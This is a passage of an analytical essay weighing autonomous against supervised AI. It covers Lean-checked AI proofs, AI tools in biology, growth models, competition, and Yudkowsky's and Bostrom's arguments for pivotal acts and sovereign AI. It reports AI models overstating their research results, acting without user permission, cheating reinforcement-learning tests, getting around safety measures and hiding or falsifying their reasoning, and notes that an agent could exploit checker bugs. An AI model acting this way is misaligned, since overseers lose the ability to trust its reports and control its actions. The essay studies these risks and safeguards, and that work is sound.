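Checking a proof by hand is far slower than checking it by machine. Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a question from one reviewer exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted all of it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean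 and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, though Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but it can still take substantial computing power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof on his own machine. He refused to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

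A person also has to check that the code proves the right theorem. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean. Someone could state Fermat's Last Theorem for all "natural numbers", forgetting that Lean counts zero as a natural number. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement, but no one could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof and the mistake may go unnoticed.

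An expert can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading one line, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. A proof would not rule out every mistake, however. For example, if the list included too much, the theorem would still be true but weaker than mathematicians think.

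People can also misread what a company has released. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily have assumed so. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

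The checker could also have a bug. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. An agent trying only to pass the check could in theory exploit a flaw instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. Still, he built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent.

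Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. People now use con-leche to check AI's work, which is slightly circular because AI helped write it. But the Riemann proof also passed several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. A false proof is unlikely to pass all of them unless they share a flaw.

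Finally, compiling a proof means running code that could do harm. AI-written code could in theory delete everything on the machine, so Buzzard put the Fermat files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The communities that verified the Riemann proof ran their checks on an inert export, which could not run malicious code. With these precautions, people can give agents great freedom to search for a proof while leaving them almost no ability to affect anything else.

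Choosing what to prove still takes judgement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of translating all known mathematics into code but fear that a rushed attempt would do lasting damage. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a library is well organised or worth building on. If agents filled a library with correct but awkward definitions, later work might have to use them for decades.

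### Biology and chemistry, where checks take longer

No software can verify a drug the way Lean verifies a proof, and laboratory tests can be slow, expensive or ambiguous. The table below applies the same questions to four systems in biology and chemistry.

| System | Who chose the problem | Who directed the steps | Who checked the result | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | DeepMind's researchers, then individual biologists | A program running a fixed calculation | Experimenters who had measured the structures | Biologists and drug developers |
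| AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses | Scientists | AI agents that propose and rank ideas | Scientists, with laboratory tests | Scientists who chose which ideas to pursue |
| Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring | The company Insilico Medicine | Company scientists using AI to find a target and design a molecule | Doctors in a randomised trial | The company, which took it into trials |
| A-Lab, which makes inorganic compounds | Researchers, from computer predictions | Software and robots | Software, then human critics | Researchers who published the results |

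AlphaFold is the best historical example of an AI tool with large benefits. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A biologist chooses a protein, and the program returns a predicted shape with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It does not act in the world or pursue projects that span multiple proteins. In a 2020 contest to predict newly measured structures unknown to the entrants, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement.

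DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later made more than 200 million predicted structures freely available. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold. AlphaFold is evidence against the claim that AI must act autonomously to produce major scientific benefits. But experimenters had measured well over 100,000 protein structures over several decades, which gave DeepMind an unusually large set of correct answers to train on. Most open questions in biology have no comparable dataset.

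Google's AI co-scientist works on less tidy problems. A scientist describes a research goal, and several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in what Genewein and colleagues call hypothesis tournaments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes using it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists selected candidates from its suggestions, and some of these suppressed leukaemia cells in laboratory tests.

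The tournament takes few resources, but it only shows which ideas the AI ranks highest. The laboratory test is a better check, though many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient. In this arrangement, people control everything that happens outside the computer. The agents can generate ideas much faster than laboratories can test them, so giving the agents more freedom would mostly add to the queue of untested ideas.

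Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The average amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

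The trial result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. A larger and longer trial would have to confirm the benefit. AI contributed information and designs, while people made the compound, treated the patients and decided whether to continue. The result supports the case for AI in drug discovery, but it is much weaker support for autonomy because no AI ran the programme.

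A-Lab had more physical autonomy than the other three systems. It is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and the software analysed the products with X-rays and adjusted the recipe after a failure. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

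A-Lab's weak point was its automated check. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the analysis had often mistaken known compounds with less regular atomic arrangements for new ones. The robots had worked for 17 days with little help, but this autonomy was of little use if the software could not identify what they had made. Unlike Lean, the software had to infer its answer from ambiguous X-ray patterns.

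### Two failures at open-ended research

AI research ought to suit AI agents because they can write the code, run the experiments and measure the results without physical lab work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It scored them by how much of the human method's improvement they achieved. If the human method raised performance by ten points, a model whose method raised it by five would score 50%.

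GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, after thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their summaries. Epoch AI could see the shortfall because it had a human result to compare them with, but a company looking for a method nobody had found would have no such result.

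The test covered only one method, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general, and a larger budget might have improved the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show how much of their work was original.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all of the engineering without a person, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. This suggests that carrying out experiments was not the main difficulty.

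Two questions are a very small sample, and the judges were not neutral. They were the original authors, who knew the subject better than anyone but may have been harder to satisfy than an outside reviewer because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Agents have also improved since July. Still, the study tests whether an agent can decide what would count as a good answer, which a proof checker does not test.

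### Long runs, human goals and cheap checks

The Fermat project is strong evidence that agents can do useful work for days with very little supervision. Having a person approve each step would have been impractical. Ten minutes on each of the 29,500 theorems would have added up to more than 4,900 hours, or over two years of full-time work. These reviews would also have added almost nothing, because Lean had already checked every proof. A weekly meeting about priorities would have taken almost no time, and Peng's occasional instructions were a similar form of oversight.

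None of these cases required an AI to choose its own ultimate goal. People decided to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, work on the Riemann hypothesis and look for a leukaemia drug. The agents chose thousands of subgoals, but their success is not evidence that large benefits require a sovereign AI with an open-ended mandate or a system that people cannot stop.

The successes also cluster where checking is cheap and reliable. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Epoch AI's experiment gives reason to doubt that this will follow automatically, because the models did badly even though the value of a training method is testable. One difference may be the cost of each attempt. Testing a step in a Lean proof costs very little, while testing a training method means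 paying to train a model, so the same budget buys far fewer attempts. But mathematics differs from AI research in other ways too, and these few cases aren't enough to establish which difference matters most.

They also cannot show what a less autonomous system would have achieved. Nobody gave Alpöge a version of Claude that could only answer questions, or made Axiom's agents wait for approval at every milestone. AlphaFold shows that a tool was enough to predict protein structures, but there is no comparable evidence for work on the Riemann hypothesis. A fair test would run the same model on the same unsolved problems several times with the same computing budget, changing only how often a person reviewed its work.

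## Economic estimates and the pressure of competition

Economists can't run such a test on a whole economy, so they build simplified economies from equations and change what AI can do in them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two such economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and can grow in number. Sytsma treats these as extremes and expects the real world to fall between them.

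### Two simulated economies

Both economies start with the same people, machines and technology. In Tool World, output each year is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65.

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. If the workforce doubled while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise by about 57%, since 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57. Agent World adds AI workers to the human ones:

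Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65.

N is the number of AI workers, and ω is the number of people each one can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Because the formula adds human and AI workers together, enough AI workers could make up for the loss of every human worker.

In Sytsma's model, the number of AI workers depends on computing power. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computer hardware, which gets 15% cheaper every year. The hardware runs AI workers, and their added output pays for more hardware. To represent AI that builds and improves more AI, Sytsma has each unit of hardware support more AI workers as its price falls, starting at some date between 2026 and 2030. Under the formula Sytsma suggests, a dollar of hardware in 2045 would support between about 36 and 670 times as many AI workers as a dollar in 2025. The human workforce would grow by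 about 13% in the same period.

Technology improves through research, and research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, give computer chips as an example: doubling their density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Sytsma's equation for this is

growth rate of A = λ × R × A^(−φ).

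R is the amount of research effort, λ is a constant that sets the starting growth rate, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At Sytsma's starting value of φ = 0.45, each time technology doubles, the economy needs 37% more research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate.

The report prints this equation differently, with the change in A on the left and A^φ on the right. That version contradicts Sytsma's description, which says that a positive φ makes research harder and that φ = 0 gives a classic model by the economist Paul Romer, in which a fixed number of researchers sustains steady growth. The form above fits this description. The difference matters little at φ = 0.45, where the printed version would require 46% more research effort instead of 37%.

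In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside the human ones, and each does the work of between one and 20 people.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of the numbers that describe AI, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
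|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Without any AI, the model economy grows by 1.8% a year, so tools add only 0.2 percentage points. Agent World's lead over Tool World averages 3.8 points, with a median of 2.6.

The headline result, that Agent World's output is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045, depends on a few extreme runs. After 20 years, an economy growing by 4.6% a year is only about 1.7 times as large as one growing by 2.0%. Even at the mean rate of 5.8%, it is about 2.1 times as large. The average is higher because growth compounds, so the fastest runs raise it disproportionately. Sytsma reports that in some runs Agent World's output was several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with output 1,000 times Tool World's would add 1.0 to the average ratio across 1,000 runs. In a typical run, Agent World's economy is therefore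 perhaps two thirds larger than Tool World's, which is still a very large gain.

In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents in these runs being inefficient and short of computing power. Another reason, judging from the equations, may be that human researchers get a boost from AI tools in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real economy with agents would presumably keep its tools, so these runs are poor evidence that agents could slow growth.

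Sytsma also asks how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for its lower output. He adds up output through 2045, discounted at 8% a year, and calculates the safety bonus that would make a planner indifferent between the two worlds. The bonus is worth 2.8 years of 2025 GDP for a planner who hardly minds risk, but only 1.2 years for a very cautious one, who gives less weight to the small chance of spectacular growth.

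Suppose people would give up 100 years of 2025 GDP to avoid a catastrophe that was otherwise certain, and had no further aversion to risk. Tool World would then be the better choice if Agent World raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest and finds that surprising, because the model leaves out nearly all the costs of agents.

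However, the required safety benefit is low partly because the calculation stops in 2045. If Agent World's faster growth continued afterwards, the required benefit would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP. The discount rate also affects the result, since at 8% a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents.

### How much follows from the definitions

Agent World grows faster largely because of how Sytsma defines a tool. Sytsma acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by design. In Tool World's production formula, AI can raise output only by improving technology through research. If an accountant uses AI to handle twice as many clients, the extra work adds nothing to output in this model unless the AI's help counts as a discovery. This is one reason Tool World grows barely faster than an economy without AI.

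The two worlds differ in capability as well as autonomy. Tool World has a collection of narrow systems, while Agent World has artificial general intelligence. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of more capable AI from the benefit of letting it act without approval.

Supervised agents fit neither world. Suppose a tenth of the workforce each supervised 20 agents, each agent did as much work as one person, and the supervisors did nothing else. The economy would have the equivalent of 2.9 times its original workforce (0.9 + 0.1 × 20). With the same capital and technology, its output would double. The agents would still work under human direction, much as the Fermat agents worked under one researcher.

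This arrangement would eventually hit a limit that Agent World doesn't have. Once everyone was supervising 20 agents, output could grow further only if each person supervised more agents or the agents became more productive. Growth as fast as in the most extreme runs would require each person to supervise far more agents, perhaps thousands or millions. So the model supports the narrower claim that if AI workers multiply far faster than people, requiring any fixed amount of human attention per worker will eventually hold growth back. It doesn't give a reason to remove supervision before then.

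Sytsma draws the stronger conclusion that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. In runs where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth was at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045, while runs with a small share of agents gained little. But the share of agents in each run depended on the model's other inputs, such as how much computing power each agent needed. When agents needed little, for example, they took over research and also made the economy grow quickly. A government that put agents into 90% of research jobs when each needed a lot of computing power would not get the same growth.

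The biggest factor in Agent World's lead is how many AI workers a unit of hardware can support, and this number is also among the least certain. Sytsma varies it a thousandfold and describes the range as highly speculative.

Other simplifications also favour Agent World. In the model, people and AI are perfect substitutes, so a shortage of human workers cannot slow production. Sytsma notes that studies of existing AI suggest people and AI often complement each other, which would make growth much slower. The model also assumes that people who lose their jobs move smoothly into other work or leisure, without the unemployment or political backlash that might delay adoption. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), another growth model, includes adjustment costs.

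### The assumption that agents are safe

Agent World also assumes that people have solved alignment, so its agents work reliably for human ends. Sytsma makes this assumption explicitly, to estimate the benefits separately from the risks.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

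Both faults are a problem for supervised agents as well as autonomous ones. A milestone review is of little use if the agent misreports its work, and an approval step is useless if the agent skips it. Advocates of supervision therefore need some progress on alignment too, unless they can enforce the approval step with software that the agent can't bypass.

The cancellation did not stop OpenAI from releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the problem seems to extend beyond one model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who told Axios that unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees doubt that anyone can release these models safely. Some think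 the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

Mills describes two causes. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but Mills's sources say the most advanced models now hide some of it or write a misleading version. These sources are anonymous and the companies haven't published the test results, so outsiders can't judge how severe the problem is. Still, the companies have commercial reasons to release their best models, which makes their employees' doubts more credible.

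If such problems take years to solve, Agent World would start late. Sytsma estimates that enabling AI to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60% of 2025 GDP in the median run, with the middle 90% of runs ranging from 20% to 380%. At the median, a two-year delay for safety work would cost roughly 120% of 2025 GDP, about the same as the value at which a very cautious planner would prefer Tool World outright.

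Some benefits could arrive without a public release. A company could use a powerful model internally for mathematics or drug design and publish the results. That would provide knowledge, but not the billions of AI workers on which Agent World's growth depends.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), presents a much more cautious model. It treats the economy as a chain of essential tasks. Making some tasks infinitely cheap then has a surprisingly small effect, because the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold everything else back.

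Suppose AI can do some group of tasks with unlimited productivity, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changes, GDP grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The number σ measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. At σ = 0, it can't replace them at all. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same upper limit as Amdahl's law, where s is the share of the process that gets faster. As σ approaches 1, the gain from unlimited productivity in even one task grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

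| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of GDP | 1% gain | 2% gain | 6% gain |
| Half of all labour, about a third of GDP | 19% gain | 50% gain | 238% gain |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent everything a person could do remotely with a computer. They estimate in their draft that, at σ = 0.3, even unlimited machine accountants, programmers and lawyers would raise GDP by only 18% if other work stayed the same. Sytsma, by contrast, assumes that AI workers can replace people at everything. But Jones and Tonetti's estimated gain is more than 12 times as large at σ = 0.75 as at σ = 0.3, so their conclusion depends heavily on the value of σ, which economists can only estimate from past data.

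Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, including in research. In one simulation, machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises very slowly, reaching 2.5% in 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential task.

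Infinite income is impossible, so it marks the point at which the equations stop describing a real economy. It results from feedback, because a larger economy pays for more research, which makes the economy grow faster. In a simple version of the process, growth accelerates when Φ, a measure of the feedback's strength, is greater than 1, and output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. In the faster simulation, Φ is about 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2%, so the formula gives about 22 years. The full simulation takes almost 40 years because people continue to do some of the essential tasks until late in the process.

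In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic about speed. In their model, discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, output becomes infinite within six years.

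Epoch AI's October test suggested that AI has not yet taken over software research in this sense. But Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti likewise find that growth can explode once AI has taken over the last essential tasks. The two groups disagree mostly about when that will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider dispute to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to arrive much sooner than Jones and Tonetti do.

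Historical evidence supports the idea of weak links but can't show how soon AI will remove them. Jones and Tonetti also rely on a shaky measurement. To estimate how quickly automation spread in the past, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which years, a step they call "heroic". If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

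The research equations differ too. In Sytsma's model, research effort must rise by 37% for each doubling of technology, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's it must rise eightfold for each doubling of the stock of ideas. The models define that stock differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap helps explain why AI researchers bring benefits so much sooner in Sytsma's model.

Autonomy is less valuable while weak links elsewhere limit output. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If a shortage of electricians limits construction, letting an AI architect work without approval will not produce many more houses.

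The same reasoning favours autonomy once AI can do nearly everything else. Requiring a person to approve each step would then become a weak link that could hold back an otherwise automatic economy. In a related example, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers can invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The case for removing people from such decisions is therefore strongest when almost all other work is already automatic, which is also when a mistake could spread furthest.

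Jones adds that, because of weak links, the risks may arrive sooner than the benefits. AI must strengthen almost every link in the chain to produce a large gain, but breaking one can be enough to cause a large loss. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might have a modest effect on GDP, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### If rivals will build agents anyway

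Some people think these estimates hardly matter because competition will bring autonomous AI anyway. They argue that a company that pays people to check its AI's work will lose customers to one that doesn't, and that a country that insists on human approval will fall behind its rivals. Sytsma's figures show that the temptation to drop these checks could be strong, since a country with a lead of even 2.6 points a year would gain a great deal of wealth and power in 20 years.

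Even if this prediction is right, it doesn't show that people need autonomous AI to get the benefits. In the following example, the numbers stand for the value of each outcome to two competing companies, after allowing for accidents.

| | Company B keeps supervision | Company B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps supervision | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| Company A drops supervision | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

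Companies A and B each gain two points by dropping supervision, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leads both to use autonomous AI, and each ends up with 5 points instead of the 8 it would have had if both had kept supervision. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each company would get 12 if both dropped supervision, perhaps because the agents turned out to be safe and very productive. Both would still drop it, but this time the outcome would be better. Someone who saw only that both companies had switched to autonomous agents couldn't tell which situation the companies were in. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence about whether autonomy benefits humanity, or even the companies themselves.

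A competitive advantage can also be worth much more to its owner than to everyone else. If a trading firm removes a human check and buys shares a fraction of a second before its rivals, much of its profit comes at their expense. If every firm does the same, none gains a lasting lead, and investors as a whole may be no better off. By contrast, when a drug company finds a cure sooner, patients benefit whichever company finds it.

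Competition creates a problem for anyone who prefers supervised AI. In the table, a company that is alone in keeping supervision gets only 3, and its customers may go to its rival. The most careful developer could then, by holding back, leave the market to careless ones. Someone who thinks supervised AI could deliver every important benefit might reasonably build autonomous AI because of what rivals were doing, if no agreement were possible. That reason would disappear if the rivals agreed to stop.

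The size of the problem depends on how much the leader gains and keeps. Sytsma simulates a single advanced economy, so the model can't show whether a cautious country would fall permanently behind or catch up by importing new technology. A country that requires human approval at home could still buy a medicine that autonomous AI designed abroad, but it would find it harder to overcome a rival's lead in weapons or cyberattacks.

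Coordination would work by changing the incentives. In the example, each company would do better to keep supervision, whatever the other did, if the expected penalty for dropping it were more than two points. With a penalty of four points, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations. Customers, insurers or courts could have the same effect by making accidents with unsupervised AI expensive for the companies. None of these measures would reduce the technical value of autonomy. If the companies would in fact get 12 points each from autonomous AI, each would lose four points under an agreement to supervise it.

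Events in 2026 suggest that competition doesn't fully determine what companies do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were releasing new models, although it could expect to replace the model soon. Mills reports that Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even when that costs it money, and that it has delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But employees at both companies told Axios they fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised the proposal. Companies that expect to lose by acting alone would have good reason to support such limits, but market leaders might also support them to hold back newer competitors.

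Limits on public releases alone would leave a large gap, because companies could still use unreleased models to race to automate their own research, where Davidson and colleagues expect the strongest feedback. According to Mills, people in the industry are debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use and give outsiders access only through selected products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An agreement to slow the race would also have to cover training and internal use, which inspectors would find much harder to see than a product on sale.

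## Threats said to require an AI that acts on its own authority

Some people have argued that if an agreement to slow the AI race fails or comes too late, the first group to build a very powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. They think that advice alone could never provide this protection.

### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep publishing better methods. He estimated that two years after one group became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be too. If the most powerful groups all held back, they would only delay the danger until weaker ones caught up.

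A careful company could build an AI too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't stop a careless company from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky concludes that someone must perform a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is destroying every GPU in the world. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a real pivotal act would take nearly as much power.

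Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe is his most important step for the debate about autonomy. He argues that if people could devise such an act by themselves, they could carry it out today. An AI would therefore have to know something that they don't, so they couldn't foresee everything its plan would do. He infers that no AI plan could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check first.

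This is an argument for a very powerful AI, but not necessarily an independent one. The AI could carry out a single order and then stop, like Bostrom's genie, or people could carry out its plan themselves. Yudkowsky argues that people's approval would protect nobody, because they couldn't judge what they were approving. If he is right, a tool is hardly safer than an agent for this purpose.

He also set a high bar for what counts as pivotal. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the Arbital wiki, where he wrote much of the alignment material, says that curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, because the danger from AI would remain. One of its examples of a pivotal act is an AI that uploads 50 researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They could do 27 years of work on alignment in a day. So a pivotal act doesn't have to be an attack on anyone, though it does have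 to change the situation in a single step.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

AI is only one of the technologies that might call for drastic protection. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the materials.

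Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, no institution can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

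Deterrence doesn't solve the problem, because a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Reducing the number of such people doesn't help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk from a technology of this kind by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many people it would take to cause devastation with a technology not yet invented, so halving the number who would try is a small change compared with that uncertainty.

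His general remedy is much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. He warns that people might have only hours or days between learning of a new threat and needing protection from it, so they would have to build these institutions beforehand.

Neither remedy requires an AI that acts on its own authority. In Bostrom's most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and a human officer reviews the recording and decides what to do. Whether people could keep that role depends on the number of false alarms. If the software flagged each of eight billion people once a year and each review took ten minutes, the work would require about 740,000 full-time officers. With one alert per person per day, it would require 270 million, and governments would probably let the software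 decide.

Bostrom says such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth that risk. If the hypothesis is true, his argument gives a much stronger reason to want fast and reliable enforcement than to want enforcement that no human institution can overrule.

### A protector that nobody can command

The case for a sovereign, an AI that acts without waiting for commands, starts from distrust of whoever would otherwise command it. *From Superinelligence* [sic], a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists as an advantage that no operator can hijack a sovereign once it is running. An oracle or a genie could give its operator decisive power over everyone else, with little protection if that person is foolish. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff similarly argues that an AI with some autonomy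 could refuse a genocidal order.

But an AI that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse people who have found a mistake in its goals. The outcome would depend on what its makers told it to do because, according to the notes, they couldn't confine it and would have to get it right on the first try.

Yudkowsky's proposal is "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which he introduced in a 2004 paper of that name. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it with an example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You have "extrapolated" your friend's wishes by imagining a better-informed version of them. A superintelligence would do this for everyone, working out what people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider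 all the arguments, and understood themselves better.

"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. For example, it would protect people from death, because nearly everyone would presumably still want to live, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because people would probably still disagree about them.

CEV is meant to avoid fixing today's values forever. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, they could have asked it to act on what they would want after learning and thinking more. CEV might also help political opponents agree on an approach before either knows the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to measure it.

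Combining everyone's wishes is much harder than guessing one friend's. Arbital discusses a "parliamentary" method, due to Bostrom, for weighing conflicting views. In the original version, the parties negotiate, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this. Say that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good, and that the other 99% would choose heaven for all. For someone in the majority, the random dictator is worth

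0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

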